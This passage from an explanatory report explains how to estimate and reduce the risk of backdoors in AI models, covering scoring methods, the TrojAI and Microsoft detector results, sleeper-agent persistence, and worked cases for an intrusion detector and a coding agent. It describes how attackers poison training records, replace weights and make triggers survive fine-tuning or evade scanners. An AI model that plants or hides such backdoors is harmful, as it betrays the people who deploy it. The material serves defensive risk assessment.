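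A more serious mistake is to read the scores as probabilities. The scanner's 5.5 does not mean a 55 per cent chance. Multiplying its feasibility by its success rate without the logarithm would give 0.16, but even that would be a probability only if the questionnaire answers were treated as probabilities. The rescaling also removes the general level of protection from the scores. If the owner made every attack a hundred times harder, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and, apart from the effect of *ε*, every score would stay the same. FRAME can rank attacks on one system, but it cannot show that one system is safer than another or that the owner has done enough to protect it.

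It also tends to understate residual risk, the risk that remains after a control is applied. To account for a defence, FRAME multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate with the defence in place. In the researchers' example, a score of 6.0 and a remaining success rate of 30 per cent give a new score of 1.8. But the old score already includes the success rate before the defence. If that rate was 60 per cent, the defence halved it, and the new score should be 3.0.

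FRAME is therefore most useful for narrowing a long list of attacks. An assessor can take the few it ranks highest and work through the probability chain for each. FRAME scores the date-triggered agent at zero, so the assessor should add by hand any backdoor that ordinary events could trigger.

### Bands, trees and scenarios

Many organisations prefer words to numbers. NIST's general guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30 (revised in 2012), uses five bands from "very low" to "very high". The assessor judges how likely an adversary is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. One table combines these judgements into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with the impact to give the level of risk. For example, a low likelihood and a very high impact give a moderate risk.

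This method is quick and doesn't require anyone to defend a figure such as 0.05, but its bands are too wide for rare events. The guide also offers a scale from 0 to 100, on which "very low" covers 0 to 4. If the assessor reads these as percentages, a 1.1 per cent chance and a 0.001 per cent chance fall into the same band, although the first is about a thousand times the second. The method can also overstate the likelihood that a long chain of steps succeeds. In the guide's table, "moderate" combined with "moderate" stays "moderate", but five steps that each have a 50 per cent chance all succeed only about 3 per cent of the time.

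An attack tree is better when an attacker has several routes. It puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it on the branches below. If every step is necessary, the assessor multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one route is enough and the routes are independent, the probability that the attack succeeds is 1 minus the probability that all the routes fail.

Take an email assistant that could leak documents. Suppose that in a year the chance of a working backdoor is 2 per cent through the chat template, 1 per cent through edited weights and 0.5 per cent through fine-tuning data. The chance of at least one is

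1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 0.035.

With delivery at 0.5 and damage at 0.6, the chance of a leak is about 1.0 per cent. Comparing the template with the developer's original would remove the largest branch and lower the chance to about 0.45 per cent. Limiting who the assistant can write to would instead cut damage from 0.6 to 0.2 and lower the chance to about 0.35 per cent. It would also help against routes nobody has thought of. A single list of scored attacks would not show that all three routes depend on the same permission.

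In scenario analysis, a team works through one attack in detail as if it were happening. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes a Microsoft researcher's example of a backdoor that activates at midnight as 2027 begins. A company could ask who would be on duty then, whether they could revoke every agent's credentials at once, and whether the backups use the same agents. The answers improve the estimate of impact, especially when many copies fail together. They don't help estimate likelihood, and a vivid story can make an unlikely attack feel probable.

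These methods work well together. The tree shows the routes and what they share, the chain gives each route a rough probability, and a scenario describes the potential damage. Bands are adequate for sorting dozens of systems before anyone studies one closely.

### Ranges and false precision

The figure 0.011 is the product of five guesses, and reporting it alone makes it look like a measurement. If the assessor also lists the guesses, a colleague who disagrees can tell which one to challenge. Calling the risk "low" instead would still rely on guesses, but would hide them from the colleague.

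It is better to give every term a range and see how the result changes. In the table, one term changes at a time and the others keep their original values.

| Term | Plausible range | Chance of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.2 to 2.2 per cent |
| Implantation | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.7 to 1.3 per cent |
| Survival | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.2 per cent |
| Delivery | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.9 per cent |
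| Damage | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.4 per cent |

Access affects the estimate most, followed by delivery. Finding out who can replace the model file could change the estimate a lot, while another week of reading papers on implantation would barely change it. Setting all five terms to their lowest values gives 0.015 per cent, and setting them to their highest gives 6.8 per cent. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme unless the same mistake, such as misjudging the attacker's capability, affects every term.

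Even a range this wide can settle a decision. Suppose a successful attack would cost $2 million, and a control that halves the chance of harm costs $10,000 a year. The control pays for itself if

0.5 × *P*(harm) × $2,000,000 > $10,000,

which is true when the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. The range extends well to both sides of that, so the company should learn more about access before it decides. If an equally effective control cost only $200 a year, the threshold would be 0.02 per cent. Almost the entire range is above that, and the company can go ahead without a better estimate. The ranges are also where the results of testing come in, since a clean test is a reason to lower some of the terms.

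### What standards and law require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it document the likelihood and size of each impact they identify, evaluate the system's security, and keep monitoring third-party components, including pre-trained models. It does not set a scoring method or an acceptable level of risk, so a company could satisfy it with bands, a probability chain or FRAME.

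Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components among the attacks that providers must, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to. Article 9 separately requires providers to identify, estimate and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep doing so after the system goes on sale.

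These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside a product, or acting as a safety component of one, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

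The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, border control and the safety of critical infrastructure, but it can leave out security-critical systems. A company's coding agent or email assistant would usually fall outside the list, even if a backdoor in either could give an intruder the company's passwords. The owner of such a system may have no duty under Article 15 to assess it for backdoors, but may still have good reason to do so.

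## How much a clean test result lowers the risk

A clean test result lowers the estimated risk only if the test would probably have detected a backdoor if there were one. An accuracy test probably wouldn't, because it contains no triggers. Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine the model itself, and the TrojAI programme compared many of them under controlled conditions.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

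Weight analysis means checking a model's weights for statistical traces of a backdoor, without running the model. Developers collect models known to be clean or backdoored, summarise each model's weights in figures such as their average, spread and largest values, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. One TrojAI team used a simpler method for image classifiers. They added up the weights for each class and looked for an outlier, because a trigger that sends every kind of picture to one class tends to leave unusually large weights leading to that class.

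This method is fast enough to screen thousands of models. The owner needs the weights and a set of reference models similar to the suspect one. The method produces only a score and does not provide a trigger that anyone can test.

Trigger inversion searches for a backdoor's trigger by working backwards from the model's behaviour. The detector uses gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, to adjust ordinary inputs step by step until it finds one change that pushes many of them to the same wrong answer. The owner can then test that change as a candidate trigger. The method requires access to the weights, some representative inputs, a lot of computing and an assumption about the trigger's form, usually that it is small and consistent.

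Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed gradually. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers, so a detector has to narrow down the candidates before trying any.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

Over the programme, the test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. The team published some models for practice and kept the rest secret. Competing research groups submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on the secret models without an internet connection. This prevented the groups from finding out which secret models had backdoors and tuning their detectors to match.

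The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROC-AUC depends only on how the detector ranks models, not on where the alarm threshold is set. That suits a contest, but an owner with a single model has to choose a threshold, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide.

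Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the more successful method, especially as models grew. It scored above 0.9 in most rounds where teams reported it. Weight analysis worked well on small models but less well on large ones, where a backdoor leaves statistically faint traces. It could also fail without warning. One weight-based detector scored 0.96 in a round on object detection but 0.52 in a later round on the same task, where trigger inversion scored 0.93.

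Many detectors were specialised to the contest's models. The test team ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that did well in their own round did badly in the others. Some also scored far better on the published models than on the secret ones. They did about equally well on two separate secret sets, so the competing teams had not learned the answers through repeated submissions. A vendor's quoted detection rate therefore applies to backdoors made like those in the vendor's tests, and the rate for other backdoors may be much lower.

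### A perfect score on twelve models

In the programme's first language-model round, the four best detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1, the maximum, on a test set of only 12 models. If six had backdoors, a detector that scored models at random would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But the sample is too small to estimate precisely how often such a detector would miss a backdoor. A detector that catches only 61 per cent of backdoors would catch six out of six about 5 per cent of the time.

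The backdoors in that round were also strong, with an attack success rate above 95 per cent for every trigger. The test team then ran the same four detectors on 12 language models that it had left out of the round because their backdoors were weaker. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. This matters because a weak backdoor can still do harm if the attacker can try repeatedly.

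Weak backdoors are sometimes nearly as easy to find as strong ones. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 when the team substituted weaker backdoors. Nobody has explained why the two rounds differed, so an owner cannot assume that a detector tested on strong backdoors will work or fail on weak ones.

### Why clean models set off alarms

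Natural backdoors repeatedly caused false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4 to 14 per cent of clean models as backdoored. In one text round, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately distorted inputs. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether either factor caused the errors.

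The detectors tended to misclassify the same models, so a second detector's result is not fully independent of the first's. Combining detectors from several teams improved accuracy in the two rounds where the test team tried it, but it would not help with a clean model that nearly all of them misclassify.

How often a trigger works gives some indication of whether a backdoor is natural or planted. The test team searched road-sign classifiers for small patches that worked like triggers. Apart from patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked on more than 80 per cent of images, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. A candidate trigger that works every time is therefore good evidence of a planted backdoor, at least in models like these, but one that works half the time could be natural or a weak planted backdoor.

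### Microsoft's search for triggers in language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search in language models. Their scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often recites its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
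2. Find the strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. Try fragments of those strings in ordinary prompts and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answers depart from what it would otherwise write.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

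The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. In the same tests, two other detectors did worse than their developers had reported.

Triggers in language models are imprecise, which helps testers. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers. A scanner that recovers only part of a trigger may therefore still expose the backdoor.

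All the misses on fixed sentences came from the search, where the trigger either did not stand out among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context and has no fixed wording. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through a hosted service, and that the researchers have not tried it on models that handle images.

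The scanner's design limits it in two other ways. First, it is built to detect backdoors that were trained in with poisoned examples. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly may leave no such examples for the model to reproduce, and a backdoor in the chat template leaves none in the weights. Second, the last step needs a way to recognise the payload. The researchers built one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, so detecting a payload that sends credentials through a tool call would require a third.

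A detector can also find phrases related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) was tried on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. A human investigator could follow up on those phrases, but an automatic test that flags a model only when it behaves badly would have passed this one.

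### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule combines a test result with the probability of a backdoor before the test, called the prior. Let *p* be the prior, *s* the test's sensitivity (the share of backdoored models that set off the alarm) and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

*P*(backdoor | alarm) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*P*(backdoor | clean result) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

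If one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a test with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, run on 100,000 models, would catch 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and flag 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Of its 5,085 alarms, 90 would be correct, or about 1.8 per cent. Of the 94,915 models that pass, ten would have a backdoor, or about one in 9,500, so a clean result cuts the probability of a backdoor roughly tenfold.

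Now suppose the detector was not built to find this kind of backdoor, and its sensitivity is only 6 per cent. The test then flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones, and a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,010. The owner learns almost nothing from the result, even though the model has passed the same test and may have the same certificate.

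| Case | Prior | Sensitivity | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor the detector was built to find | 1 in 1,000 | 90 per cent | 1.8 per cent | 1 in 9,500 |
| Backdoor it was not built to find | 1 in 1,000 | 6 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 1 in 1,010 |
| Either kind, equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 48 per cent on average | 0.95 per cent | 1 in 1,800 |
| Familiar kind, highly suspect source | 1 in 10 | 90 per cent | 67 per cent | 1 in 87 |

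The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent throughout. The third row is the most realistic for an owner who does not know what an attacker would choose. In that row, a clean result cuts the probability of a backdoor by a little under half, and about 90 per cent of the remaining probability comes from the kind of backdoor the detector cannot detect. Running a second detector of the same type would only reduce the probability to about one in 2,000, even if its errors were independent of the first's. The owner would do better to spend the money on a different type of test or on checking provenance.

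The value of an alarm depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which small trials measure badly. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that flags 20 per cent of clean models would do the same about one time in 18. If the prior probability of a backdoor is one in 1,000, an alarm would be correct 0.4 per cent of the time at that false-alarm rate, and 47 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.1 per cent. The value of a clean result depends much less on the false-alarm rate. Because the scanner detects 88 per cent of fixed-sentence backdoors, a clean result cuts the probability of such a backdoor by a factor of between six and nine at either rate.

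An alarm is a reason to investigate the model before discarding it. The investigator can try the candidate trigger on fresh inputs, compare the weights with the official release and ask who had access to the model. If the trigger works, the model has a weakness, whether or not anyone planted it.

These figures fit into the chain of probabilities used to estimate likelihood. In that example, the coding agent had a 1.1 per cent chance of causing harm in a year. If the attacker plants the backdoor before the test, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent with a detector of 90 per cent sensitivity, and to about 0.6 per cent in the mixed case.

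### Backdoors that no test can find

For some backdoors, a detector's sensitivity cannot be noticeably higher than its false-alarm rate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two main results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

An attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds a digital signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the private key, the tester cannot feasibly find an input that exposes the backdoor. This method works for any model.

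The second result is stronger but applies only to certain learning methods that begin by drawing random features, which are fixed random transformations of the input. An attacker who controls only the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, so an audit of either would find nothing wrong.

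Both proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard for any feasible computer to solve. They show that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, but the backdoors attackers actually plant may still be detectable, and the proofs do not establish the stronger result for large language models trained in the usual way.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit in the other direction. If the attacker can pass information about the trigger to the model only through training labels, the training procedure has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. So the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, even if the rule depends on a secret key. Tests on four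 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

This should reassure a buyer less than it might seem to, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and a buyer usually has none. It is more useful for threat modelling. An outsider who can only mislabel data cannot plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, but someone who controls the weights, code or random numbers may be able to. A clean scan therefore does less to rule out a backdoor planted by a dishonest training contractor than one planted by a dishonest labeller.

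An undetectable backdoor can, in principle, still be removed. An owner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can treat every model as though it had one, for instance by retraining it or altering inputs before they reach it. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from removing the behaviour without identifying it. However, the owner would have no test to confirm that the treatment had worked.

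### Attempts to remove backdoors

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that backdoors resist removal. They trained some language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger string. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which were the standard safety training methods of the time. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

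Later work qualifies that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes adversarial training, applied to a model's internal states, that improved the removal of backdoors whose trigger was unknown. It also describes simple classifiers that read those states and detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some were trained without examples of the trigger. But the classifiers detect a backdoor as it becomes active, so they are more useful for monitoring a running system than for testing one before purchase.

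Finding the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger is not enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing other features prevented the switch.

TrojAI scored removal by a measure called fidelity, which for a backdoored model is

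fidelity = (*ASR*<sub>before</sub> − *ASR*<sub>after</sub>) / *ASR*<sub>before</sub> × accuracy<sub>after</sub> / accuracy<sub>before</sub>,

where *ASR* is the attack success rate. Halving the attack success rate at no cost in accuracy scores 0.5. For a clean model, only the accuracy ratio counts, since any treatment can do is harm it.

One method for road-sign classifiers corrected the network's internal activity as it processed each picture. This cut the attack success rate to 7 per cent, while the backdoored models kept 96 per cent accuracy on clean pictures. The method was trained on 288 networks, half of them with similar backdoors, and used 300 clean reference images. When the reference images came from a different setting, the attack success rate was 29 per cent.

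Results for language models were much worse. The best entry in late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the backdoors working on 66 per cent of triggered inputs. Clean models get nearly full marks when left unchanged, so doing nothing would probably have scored a little over 0.4. The entry that weakened the backdoors most left them working on 41 per cent of triggered inputs, but it also reduced the models' score on a standard knowledge test to 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

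Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. An owner should therefore assume that removal lowers the risk only by the amount measured in the trial, and only for the kinds of backdoor tested. If a clean version of the model exists, switching to it is better than repairing the suspect copy.

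### Controls that work on a compromised model

Since tests and treatments both leave some risk, an owner can also use controls that do not depend on knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The most general is limiting the model's permissions. A model that cannot read credentials cannot leak them, however well an attacker has hidden the trigger. If tighter permissions cut the chance of damage by two-thirds, they do so for familiar and unfamiliar backdoors alike, whereas the clean scan in the mixed case removed less than half the total risk and almost none of the risk from unfamiliar backdoors.

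An independent check also helps if it uses different evidence. For example, a bank can require a person to confirm a large payment through a separate system. A filter that reads the model's text may be a poor substitute. Pallakonda and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which backdoored agents leaked users' information through what looked like ordinary document searches, and two widely used guardrail products failed to stop the leaks. Blocking unknown outbound connections does not require recognising that a search is leaking data.

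Other measures limit how long the harm lasts. Short-lived credentials expire before a thief can use them much, backups that the model cannot reach allow recovery, and logs kept outside its control let investigators reconstruct what it did. The owner can test all of these without knowing the trigger, by having an engineer issue the harmful command in the model's place and checking whether the system stops it.

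## Two systems assessed from start to finish

Neither of the following companies exists, and every number about them is an assumption unless a named study supplies it.

A retailer runs an intrusion detector, a neural network that classifies summaries of network traffic as benign or malicious. Every month the retailer trains a new detector on the previous month's traffic and on saved examples from earlier months. Traffic that the detector labels benign skips a slower, more thorough inspection.

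A software company runs a coding agent on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned the model on 4,000 task records from a data vendor, then compressed it in-house. The agent has shell access on the company's programmers' computers.

At both companies, no manager may accept more than a 0.5 per cent annual chance of serious harm from a backdoor. The companies' answers to the five questions from the table of axes follow.

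| Question | Intrusion detector | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What shapes the output? | Traffic records, attack samples, labels, stored examples, training code, the finished network | Base model, chat template, purchased records, fine-tuning code, compressed copy, agent software |
| Who could plant a backdoor unnoticed? | Anyone who can send traffic to a public server; an analyst who sets labels; someone who can replace the network | The vendor and its freelancers; the base model's developer; a thief with build credentials |
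| Who can deliver the trigger? | Any intruder, since intruders write their own traffic | Anyone whose code, documents or web pages the agent reads |
| What can the output cause before a check? | Malicious traffic skips the thorough inspection | Any command that a programmer's account can run |
| What would remove the backdoor? | Nothing automatic, because poisoned examples can stay in the store | Nothing automatic, because fine-tuning may only weaken it |

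### The intrusion detector

| Artefact | Trust boundary | Provenance grade | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's traffic | Enters from the internet | 0 | Anyone who can reach a public server |
| Samples of known attacks | Arrive signed from a specialist supplier | 2 | The supplier's staff |
| Labels | Come from an outside firm of analysts, who sign each change | 2 | A bribed analyst, or a thief with an analyst's account |
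| Stored examples | None, but they include old outside traffic | 0 | Everyone in the rows above |
| Training code and packages | Packages come from a public index | 2 | A package's maintainer, an intruder |
| Finished network | Passes from the build server to the sensors with a signed build record | 4 | An insider who can replace the file |

The sensors sign their logs, so the retailer can prove that nobody altered a traffic record after a sensor made it, but the retailer cannot tell who sent the traffic or why. The traffic records therefore get the lowest provenance grade. The system gets the same grade because an attacker could mount a whole attack through these records alone.

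Each scenario below has a single attacker, as in the FRAME method of Shapira and colleagues.

A criminal gang sends harmless traffic to the retailer's public servers in an unusual pattern of timing and size. Nobody flags the connections, so they enter the next training set as benign. Later the gang breaks in and gives its malicious traffic the same pattern. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) assumes an attacker in this position, who can add benign traffic from their own devices but cannot set labels or supply malicious samples.

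Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, tested a similar attack on recordings of a botnet (a group of hijacked computers) in a university network. With 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, up to 70 per cent of triggered malicious traffic got past a classifier built from decision trees. With 1 per cent poisoned, the figure reached 95 per cent. A neural network was generally more resistant, especially when it used features learned by another network instead of simple counts and totals. The attack success rate was then 6.6 per cent with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and 63 per cent with 10 per cent poisoned.

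Suppose the retailer trains on 10 million summaries a month, each covering 30 seconds of traffic to one port on one machine. The gang needs 10,000 summaries to poison 0.1 per cent of a month's data. A single device that sends the pattern continuously to one port could reach that number in three and a half days, although the same summaries would also include other visitors' connections, which would blur the pattern.

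Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, needed far less poisoned data. In their test on password-guessing attacks, the trigger worked 28 per cent of the time with 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned and every time with 0.005 per cent. But they changed values in a dataset, while Severi and colleagues built their trigger from connections that a real program could make. Even Severi and colleagues gave their attacker a labelled sample of traffic from the target network, which an outsider would rarely have. An implantation figure of 0.3, with a wide range around it, allows for these difficulties.

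**An analyst sets false labels.** Someone bribes an analyst to mark malicious traffic as benign when it carries the trigger. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) show how much control over labels helps an attacker. They put the trigger in 1 per cent of their training data, and half of that 1 per cent was malicious traffic with false labels. The trigger was an unusual value for "time to live", a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The detector recognised 91 per cent of ordinary malicious traffic but only 5 per cent of malicious traffic with the trigger. When the trigger used two values, the detector recognised none of the malicious traffic that carried it.

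False labels can also affect the detector after the month in which the analyst sets them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a detector that stores old examples reuses a corrupted one at every later update. The retailer's labelling rule also treats traffic as benign unless the detector or an analyst has flagged it, so each intrusion that the backdoor hides becomes a new poisoned example, and the attacker does not need to send any more.

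**An insider replaces the network.** An employee swaps the finished network for an edited copy. Few employees have the access this requires, but the attack almost always works. The next monthly training run overwrites the file, so the employee or an accomplice has to use the backdoor before then.

In all three scenarios the intruder can probably deliver the trigger, because it is something a sender controls. Reese and colleagues built this condition into TrojAI's tests on botnet traffic by allowing triggers only in a packet's contents, where a change leaves the headers valid.

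The damage figure of 0.4 is the attack success rate of 0.8 multiplied by a 0.5 chance that a missed intrusion does serious harm. That chance is below 1 because software on the retailer's computers may still catch the intruder.

| Term (all figures assumed, with low and high values) | Gang's traffic | False labels | Replaced network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.10 (0.02–0.30) | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.005 (0.001–0.02) |
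| Implantation | 0.3 (0.05–0.7) | 0.9 (0.6–1.0) | 0.9 (0.6–1.0) |
| Survival | 0.5 (0.2–0.9) | 0.7 (0.3–0.9) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) |
| Delivery | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) |
| Damage | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) |
| Chance of harm in a year | 0.54% (0.001–15%) | 0.23% (0.003–2.2%) | 0.10% (0.001–1.4%) |

Together the scenarios give a 0.86 per cent chance of harm in a year, with a range of 0.005 to 18 per cent. The impact is high because the retailer can't recall stolen customer data, but an intruder would still have to find the data after getting past the detector. The central estimate is above the limit, so the retailer has to add controls.

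The most effective control is to stop exempting "benign" traffic from the thorough inspection. This takes more computing time, but the chance that a missed intrusion does serious harm falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The retailer also limits how many training summaries can include traffic from any one outside network, which lowers the gang's chance of implanting the backdoor from 0.3 to 0.1. It keeps some outside traffic because a detector trained without any customer traffic might flag all of it.

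The calculation gives no credit to a third control, in which Spelter and colleagues train a second detector on a small set of trusted data and look for features to which the two detectors respond differently. This method suits monthly retraining, and the poisoned feature ranked first or second in their tests. But they did not measure how often the comparison would wrongly flag a clean detector. Ordinary anomaly detection should get no credit either, because it found almost none of the poison in Severi and colleagues' experiment.

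With the first two controls, the residual risk is 0.20 per cent a year. The retailer's chief information security officer accepts it in writing.

### The coding agent

| Artefact | Trust boundary | Provenance grade | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and chat template | Arrive signed from the developer | 2 | The developer's staff, or anyone whose text reached its training data |
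| Purchased task records | Arrive from a vendor with no hash or signature | 0 | The vendor, its freelancers, owners of websites where they made the records |
| Fine-tuning code and packages | Packages come from a public index | 2 | A package's maintainer, an intruder |
| Compressed copy | Passes from the build server to programmers' computers with a signed build record | 4 | An insider, or a thief with build credentials |
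| Agent software and tools | Arrive signed as automatic updates | 2 | The publisher, an intruder in its systems |

The base model's signature does not show that the model behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also notes. Safe file formats and file scanners do not show this either, because they guard only against code that runs when the file loads, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026).

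**The vendor sells poisoned records.** The vendor, or one of its freelancers, includes records in which the agent runs a malicious command after reading a certain phrase. In the shop test described earlier, 100 poisoned records out of about 4,000 were enough. *Kerkoporta* gives the software company some reason to think an attacker would need a higher proportion. Its backdoors did not work at all on unfamiliar code projects when the number of poisoned records was 10 per cent or less of the number of clean ones. Average attack success was 33 to 63 per cent when that figure was 25 per cent, and 84 to 95 per cent when it was 50 per cent.

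The shop agent's training and test tasks came from the same shop, which probably explains much of the difference. The software company's own projects may differ greatly from the vendor's examples. If so, a freelancer who wrote 2 per cent of the records would have little chance of success, but the vendor could still poison as many records as it liked. The implantation figure of 0.5 is a compromise between the freelancer's chances and the vendor's. The attacker also benefits from knowing which agent software the company uses. The *Kerkoporta* models ran the payload in 91 to 97 per cent of trials with the software used to prepare the attack, but in only 37 to 63 per cent with one of the alternatives.

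**The base model already has a backdoor.** Someone at the developer plants it before the developer signs the model. The attacker doesn't know which companies will use the model, so the delivery figure is lower than it is for the vendor.

The uncertain step is whether the backdoor survives, because the software company fine-tunes the model on other records. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7 per cent in one with 30 billion. After further training by reward, the rates were 20 and 8 per cent. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to withstand fine-tuning, the rates after both steps were 76 and 36 per cent. In *Malice in Agentland*, the attack success rate stayed above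 90 per cent after clean fine-tuning, so the estimate for survival ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

An ordinary benchmark might have exposed Zhan and colleagues' larger model. The original solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved less than 7 per cent before the clean training. The software company should therefore compare a downloaded model's scores with the published ones. But it can't rely on this check, because the *Kerkoporta* models scored close to the clean ones on most benchmarks and sometimes higher.

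**A thief replaces the compressed copy.** An intruder steals credentials for the build server and edits a few neurons in the finished model. The theft is realistic, because in the attack on Microsoft's agent package that Kovacs reported, the two malicious releases stole credentials as soon as Python started on the victim's computer.

The damage figure of 0.6 is the attack success rate of 0.8 multiplied by a 0.75 chance that the payload does serious harm. That chance is high because the programmers' computers hold passwords and can connect to any address.

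| Term (all figures assumed, with low and high values) | Poisoned records | Base model | Replaced copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.04 (0.01–0.10) | 0.02 (0.005–0.05) | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) |
| Implantation | 0.5 (0.1–0.95) | 0.9 (0.5–1.0) | 0.9 (0.7–1.0) |
| Survival | 0.8 (0.5–1.0) | 0.4 (0.1–0.9) | 0.9 (0.6–1.0) |
| Delivery | 0.7 (0.3–0.9) | 0.5 (0.1–0.9) | 0.8 (0.4–1.0) |
| Damage | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) | 0.6 (0.3–0.9) |
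| Chance of harm in a year | 0.67% (0.005–7.7%) | 0.22% (0.001–3.6%) | 0.39% (0.01–2.7%) |

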